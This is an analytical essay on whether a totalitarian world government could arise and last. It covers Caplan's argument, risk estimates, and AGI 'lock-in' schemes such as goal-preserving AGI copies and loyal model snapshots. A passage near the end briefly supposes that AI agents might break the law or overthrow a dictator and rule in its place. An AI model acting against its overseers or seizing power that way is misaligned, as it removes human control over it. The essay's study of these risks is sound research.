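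When a chatbot refuses to answer, people at least know that something is being hidden. It could instead answer a question about nurses' wages in Canada correctly and then dwell on Canadian rents. Every statement might be true, and the user would see no sign that anything had been left out. No study has yet measured whether answers like this change how people rate their own government. The East German experience suggests that outright lies would be riskier, at least about events that people can check with a relative abroad.

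AI also makes foreign information easier to get. It can translate a Canadian newspaper into good Chinese, and a model small enough to fit on a memory card can answer questions about wages in Seoul without an internet connection. But the Beijing students had free access to foreign news and mostly ignored it. If lack of interest is the main obstacle, a convenient domestic chatbot will probably do more in ordinary times to keep people uninformed than translation will do to inform them.

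Interest in uncensored information can rise quickly in a crisis. Keng-Chi Chang, Roberts and two colleagues found in a 2022 study that more people in China got around censorship during the first Covid lockdowns, and many of them then saw sensitive material unrelated to the disease. A government that relies on people's lack of interest would lose that protection when it was most vulnerable.

Leaders still face the problem of what they themselves should know. If they use the filtered chatbot, they may not realise how far behind the country is. If they keep an uncensored one for themselves, they can lose faith in the system even if the public never sees what they see.

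### When democracies look worse

Comparison helps a dictatorship when the freer countries look poor or disorderly. If a dictatorship starts with a quarter of a democracy's income per person and grows at 4% a year while the democracy grows at 2%, it will take about 71 years to catch up. Its citizens will see the gap narrowing long before then, and they may care more about that than about the remaining difference.

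Leaders make such comparisons too. Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, recalled in *Dealing with China* (2015) that the senior Chinese official Wang Qishan told him China was no longer sure it should learn from America. The Chinese Communist Party has also studied the Soviet collapse at length and treats it as a warning. For an official in Beijing in the 1990s, Russia may have been a more relevant comparison than a Houston supermarket. Russian incomes fell sharply after communism ended, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years.

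Chinese institutions now promote a favourable comparison abroad as well as at home. In September 2026 a think tank at Renmin University published a report on how foreign views of China are changing, and Club de Madrid's *Think tank report explores profound shift in global perceptions of China* (2026) announced that China could be the most "aspired to" major economy by 2050, a forecast from an institution with an interest in it. According to Pew Research Center figures quoted by Huang in *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public's Views of China's Global Standing*, a median of 73% of people across 14 advanced economies had an unfavourable view of China in 2020. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, including poorer ones, found that a median of 54% did.

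Democracies' troubles can help a dictator even if they don't make people admire dictatorship. Someone who thinks their own government is corrupt may still decide that protest isn't worth the risk if elected governments abroad seem no better. Open societies also publish their failures, so a censor can fill the news with real foreign riots and shootings, while a dictatorship's failures are harder to find. Even an unfiltered comparison could therefore make the difference between the two systems look smaller than it is, and if no free country were left, nobody could make the comparison.

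## Whether a totalitarian government could rule the world and last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian government could last far longer than any past tyranny if it ruled the whole world.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad, because he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved, and conditions were comparatively good by the time later leaders began reforms. Caplan therefore thinks these systems ended because those leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems didn't work.

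The succession problem is the risk that a regime changes or breaks when one leader takes over from another. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and demoralised the party by admitting that Stalin had been a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping gave farming back to families. Mikhail Gorbachev started reforms that he couldn't control. Caplan thinks the most important reason new leaders softened these regimes was that richer and happier countries existed, and senior officials were the people most likely to have seen them.

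A regime could avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. Its next few generations of leaders would probably stay loyal, but it would learn little from abroad and grow so slowly that a foreign power could eventually remove it at little risk. A world government could isolate its leaders without this danger, because there would be no other country to overtake it. Caplan adds that stagnation might even make such a government safer, since a ruler who forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous.

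He thinks totalitarianism would also be more stable than it was in the twentieth century if a few totalitarian states divided up the world, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, because people in each state would see only poor and frightened neighbours. But having more governments makes it more likely that one will liberalise. If each had a 1% chance of liberalising in any year, a single world state would last a median of 69 years before doing so, while the first of three states would liberalise after a median of 23.

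The weakest step in the argument is the claim that foreign examples caused the softening. Stalin's successors freed more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953, six years before Khrushchev first visited the United States. They had a more immediate reason to end the terror, since it had killed many senior officials and could have killed them too. Deng had a similar reason, because Mao had purged him twice. The leaders of a world government would also have reason to fear their own police, so some softening would probably happen without any foreign example, though it might not go far. Caplan himself notes that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear after Stalin.

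North Korea gives a different reason for doubt, because power has passed from father to son there twice without much softening, even though a far richer country lies next door. Isolation may explain this, as Caplan would expect, but Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. An heir whose family would lose everything if the regime fell has good reason to preserve it, whatever he has seen abroad.

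### Technologies that could solve the succession problem

Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance to make totalitarian rule last much longer. Stalin's and Mao's police kept control without it, and the people who eventually changed the system were at the top of the party. When he first summarised his argument on Econlib, he wrote that the great technological danger was anything that helped a regime solve the succession problem.

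Life extension would be one solution. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Their reigns were too short to support that belief. They ruled for about fifty years between them, and even if each had faced a 2% risk of overthrow every year, the chance that neither would fall in that time was more than one in three. At the same risk, a Stalin who never aged would have had only a 23% chance of lasting from 1953 to 2026.

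Another solution would be to scan officials' brains for secret doubts. Suppose that one in five junior officials is a secret sceptic, and that a scan before each promotion removes half of the sceptics and a tenth of the loyal officials. After five promotions, only about 1% of the remaining officials would be sceptics if the errors in each scan were independent of those in the others. If the same people fooled the scan every time, about 12% would be. Scans might not have stopped Gorbachev, because he seems to have sincerely believed in socialism when the Politburo chose him. Someone would also need the power to scan the leader and act on the result, and that person would be a dangerous rival.

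Caplan also worries that a regime might screen out party members with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking, and eventually breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. Political views are partly heritable, but a great many genes each have a tiny effect, so early screening would predict any one person's views poorly. Drugs that made people docile without making them less productive could work sooner. Caplan accepts that a regime with these tools might be less violent than Stalin's, because people would want to obey. He would leave the technologies to individuals, since parents would choose many different traits for their children, but he would closely scrutinise any government that used them.

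### Two estimates of the risk

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also explains how various developments would change his estimate.

| What happens in the next thousand years | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
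| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

These figures imply that Caplan puts the chance of a single world government at no more than about 20%, because 20% of 25% is already 5%. Yet he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. He may have been thinking of a looser union whose members remained separate countries, but then the risk would depend on how much power the union had.

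Caplan gave a number to make his view easier to argue with, though he didn't think the number was precise. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that the danger was worth thinking about but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three chances:

- a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for a ruler to become entrenched;
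- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it for this;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is about 0.3%. The last factor is the lowest because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate many social changes. It also matters most because it could be up to twenty times higher, while each of the others could be at most four times higher.

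| Change to the calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Entrenchment is certain to be possible | 1.3% |
| Someone is certain to try | 1.3% |
| The chance of success is 25% instead of 5% | 1.6% |
| Entrenchment is possible and someone tries | 5% |
| Any attempt is certain to succeed | 6.3% |

The first two factors now look too low. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) by 2045, on one definition of the term. Rulers have also seldom turned down a chance to keep power. If both factors were 75%, the overall risk would be 2.8%. Several rulers might also try. If five tried independently, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 23% chance that at least one succeeded.

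The calculation also omits a case 80,000 Hours describes, in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country without dominating the others. Such a government would not need a decisive advantage over all its rivals, so the chance of a very long dictatorship somewhere in the world must be higher than 0.3%.

An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* put the risk much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's covers a thousand years and comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. The same version quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a regime could do permanent damage without lasting forever if, by the time it ended, humanity was more likely to die out than to recover.

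### Goals that outlive the ruler

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed technical argument that a regime could last almost indefinitely. It argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a complicated set of goals, and to run institutions that pursued them, for millions of years or longer. It does not predict that anyone will do this.

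The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the method in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A dominant power writes a constitution, then trains an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. The AGI either runs the country or settles disputes for military and police robots that also obey the constitution. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reloads the original to check newer AI systems, because those systems have to learn and learning could change their goals. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

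Human institutions drift partly because nobody can copy a founder's mind, but computers can copy an AI exactly and repair the copies. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular bit wrong between yearly checks, and each check sets that bit in every copy to the value most copies have.

| Number of copies | Chance of an error surviving one check | Chance over a thousand years |
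|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% |

An AGI would contain a vast number of digits, so a real system would need more copies or more sophisticated methods, but engineers already know how to do both. Error correction works only against independent errors. It would not help if an attacker altered every copy at once, and it would preserve any flaw in the original AGI.

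The argument therefore assumes that people can build AGI and give it the goal they intend. The AGI must also apply that goal sensibly in situations its founders never imagined. Its owners must dominate the world, or at least be able to keep their part of it, and no disaster can destroy all the copies.

Rulers would also have to be willing to set up such a system before they died. They might hesitate, because an AGI that nobody can redirect later might also prevent its founder from changing course. A ruler with a 3% risk of dying each year who delayed the decision for ten years would have a 26% chance of dying before making it.

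*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly limit its use of AI, gives reasons to doubt that keeping an AI's goals fixed would be easy. AI behaviour is already difficult to steer, and making it persist through many generations of systems would presumably be harder. Keeping the goals fixed would also mean suppressing people's ability to change them, an ability researchers often consider necessary for preventing accidents.

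In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a regime could stop its AI workers' loyalty from drifting by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workers with fresh copies. But the new copies would lack what the old ones had learned, and passing those lessons on could bring back some of the drift.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill also describes how people's values could persist. If Stalin could have copied his mind or trained a close imitation of it, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later ruler could design AI citizens, and perhaps human children, to support the regime. MacAskill argues that a dictator who was certain nobody would rebel would not need to watch people, so the dictatorship need not be totalitarian. But choosing everyone's opinions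 in advance would still be an attempt to control private life, and a more complete one than Stalin's.

A regime could secure itself in stages rather than solve every problem at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. Each regime in the table has a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before.

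| How the danger changes | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly risk stays the same | about 1 in 650,000 | None |
| The risk is 10% in every period | 48% | None |
| The risk halves from each period to the next | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, the yearly risk keeps roughly halving, but the regime still falls eventually. A regime can last forever only if its yearly risk shrinks faster than its periods of security lengthen.

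### Conquest and capture

No conqueror has come close to ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its peak ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols ruled a fifth of the land and 30% of the people. About a third of the world's people lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s, but the two largest, the Soviet and Chinese governments, had been rivals for over twenty years. Nuclear weapons now make it extremely dangerous to invade a great power.

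A large lead in AI might avoid that danger. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subdue other countries. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its inventor could rearrange world politics.

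In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note from Forethought, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar take Bostrom's possibility more seriously. They argue that if AI quickly improves itself, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It might be able to disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building equally powerful AI. They think a government project is more likely to reach this position than a company, because a government can take control of a company on its territory.

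The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI improves. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if AI capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Theft could wipe out the lead, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that other countries might get access to the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Leads of several months already exist, but no country has yet used one to dominate the world.

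Caplan thinks a world government would form democratically, if at all, and might turn totalitarian later. His main example is the European Union, which had moved perhaps halfway to regional government without conquest. Britain's departure in 2020 shows that such unions can also shrink. Bostrom had asked him whether a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than many separate countries do.

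How much of the time the world would be totalitarian depends on how often governments turn totalitarian and how often they recover. Suppose a democracy has a 0.1% chance of turning totalitarian in any year, and a totalitarian regime has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, a country would be totalitarian about 5% of the time. If a world government had the same 0.1% chance of turning totalitarian but only a 0.07% chance of recovering, the world would be totalitarian 59% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the world government's founders would have to reduce its chance of turning totalitarian to about one in 29,000 a year.

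Having no rivals might not make recovery so much rarer, though. Foreign intervention ended only 4% of postwar dictatorships, so the absence of foreign armies would have little effect by itself. Most of the effect would have to come from leaders no longer having a better system to compare with their own, and there is little evidence that such comparisons change leaders' minds.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a coalition of democracies should govern the first AGI project, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%. They would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

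They also want the arrangement to be temporary. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that started under interim agreements. Its members began renegotiating after five years, and the final agreements took effect four years later. But an expiry date only works if the government respects it. By MacAskill's reasoning, people who are secure in power for ten years may be able to stay there for another twenty.

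### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

People might accept a world government despite these dangers if it could prevent something worse. According to Futurism, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that would destroy the civilisation that invented it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials, for example, a few murderous people could destroy many cities.

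Ordinary policing could not cope with such a technology. Suppose that one in ten million people, or 800 people worldwide, wanted to cause a global catastrophe, and that each had a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. Without policing, an average of eight attempts a year would succeed. Police who stopped 99% of these would still leave an 8% yearly chance of catastrophe. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, they would have to stop all but about one in 8,000 of these attempts.

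This is why Bostrom's scenario involves watching everyone. People would wear "freedom tags", which Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, describes as necklaces with cameras pointing in several directions. AI would monitor the recordings. Countries would also need a way to make one another take part, since a single country that refused could let the catastrophe happen.

Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", although Futurism reported that he thinks it will be necessary. He was describing what it would take to be safe if such dangerous technologies turned out to be possible, and nobody knows whether they are.

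Caplan replies that fear of catastrophe can itself lead to tyranny. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a terrible evil and that only great sacrifices can end it. For communists the evil was private ownership of industry, and for Nazis it was racial decline. Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of environmental or other disasters could lead people to create a world government, which might become a greater disaster. He thinks moderation has a better historical record, since countries that did nothing special about poverty often grew rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

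Poverty is a poor comparison, because a country that waits too long to deal with it can still act later, which is impossible after extinction. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity was otherwise doomed. He estimates that moving from today's number of countries to a single one would raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%. On these figures, anyone who considers that outcome as bad as extinction should want a world government only if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points or more.

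Narrower measures could deal with some of the dangers at much less risk to freedom. Inspectors could check the firms that make DNA to order, or the data centres that train the most powerful AI, without watching everyone else. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether broader surveillance would be worth the political danger and recommends research on how to make it compatible with privacy and public oversight. MacAskill expects leaders to have good reasons to expand surveillance if AI makes biological weapons easy to build, but the same surveillance would help them stay in power.

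### Breakaway regions and disobedient AI

A world government would still depend on whoever ran its regions. If it had twenty governors, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of trying to break away, one would try about every ten years. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the median time to the first successful breakaway would be about 70 years. An independent region could liberalise, attract refugees and give everyone else something to compare their own lives with.

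Officials of a world government might also have less reason to stay united, because it would have no real foreign enemy. Orwell thought that foreign enemies help totalitarian regimes keep up their ideological fervour, and a common enemy seems to have held many revolutionary regimes together. A world government could invent an enemy, but its senior officials would probably know it was invented.

AI governors might solve this problem if they all had the same goal and no ambitions of their own. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes. If an unforeseen event led one copy to misinterpret the constitution, the others probably would too, and the checks against the original might not reveal the error.

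*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Police can frighten a person into confessing or obeying, but they can't threaten an AI agent, which might break the law or work against the regime. This is a weakness for governments that rely on fear, but they could retrain an AI or replace it with an older copy, which they can't do with a general. The weakness would matter most if those controls failed. Even then, an AI that overthrew a dictator might rule in the dictator's place rather than free anyone.

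### Whether stagnation matters without rivals

A world government could have all the economic problems of earlier totalitarian states, but no foreign country could take advantage of them. Japan's history partly supports Caplan's view that the absence of foreign rivals would make stagnation much safer for the government. In the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and soon limited European trade to the Dutch. Their government was not totalitarian, and the economy still grew. But Japan fell far behind Europe in technology, and the shoguns stayed in power for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

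The fall of China's Ming dynasty shows that weak governments can also collapse from within. In the 1630s and 1640s, drought, famine and disease struck when the government was already struggling to pay its soldiers. A Chinese rebel army captured Beijing in 1644, shortly before the Manchus arrived from the north-east and founded a new dynasty.

Stagnation makes such shocks more dangerous because it leaves the state less to spare. Suppose a state produces 100 units of output a year and needs 60 to keep its people alive and 20 to pay its police and supporters. If a volcanic eruption ruined harvests and cut output by a quarter, the state would be 5 units short. If output had first grown by 1% a year for fifty years while its needs stayed the same, it would still have 123 units after the eruption, more than the 80 it needed.

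A totalitarian government might also be slow to notice a coming disaster, because its officials would be afraid to report bad news. Caplan makes this point, but adds that such governments can be very effective once they take a problem seriously. Stalin's government, for instance, developed nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over everything else in the economy.

The risk from even rare shocks would add up over centuries. If a severe shock with a 10% chance of ending the regime came every hundred years, the yearly risk would be about 0.1%. The regime's median lifetime would then be about 690 years, even if it faced no other danger. A government that never improved its defences could not reduce this risk, so it would never reach escape velocity.

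People could also compare the present with the past. If a government took over a rich and free world, its subjects would remember that world, but sixty years later only the old would. Books and films would last longer, so the government would have to find and destroy them or use AI to rewrite them. If it succeeded, later leaders might know as little about free societies as Caplan's argument requires.

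Caplan and MacAskill describe different kinds of world government. Caplan's could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals. MacAskill's would survive because its technology would be so advanced that it could predict or manage almost any disaster, with little left to invent. To turn the first into the second, a ruler would need a period of rapid innovation, which would bring the new ideas and powerful experts that Caplan's ruler would want to avoid. AI systems could do the experts' research, but the ruler would then depend on AI that kept changing. A totalitarian government would therefore probably last longer if it took over a world that already had the technology it needed than if it had to develop that technology itself.
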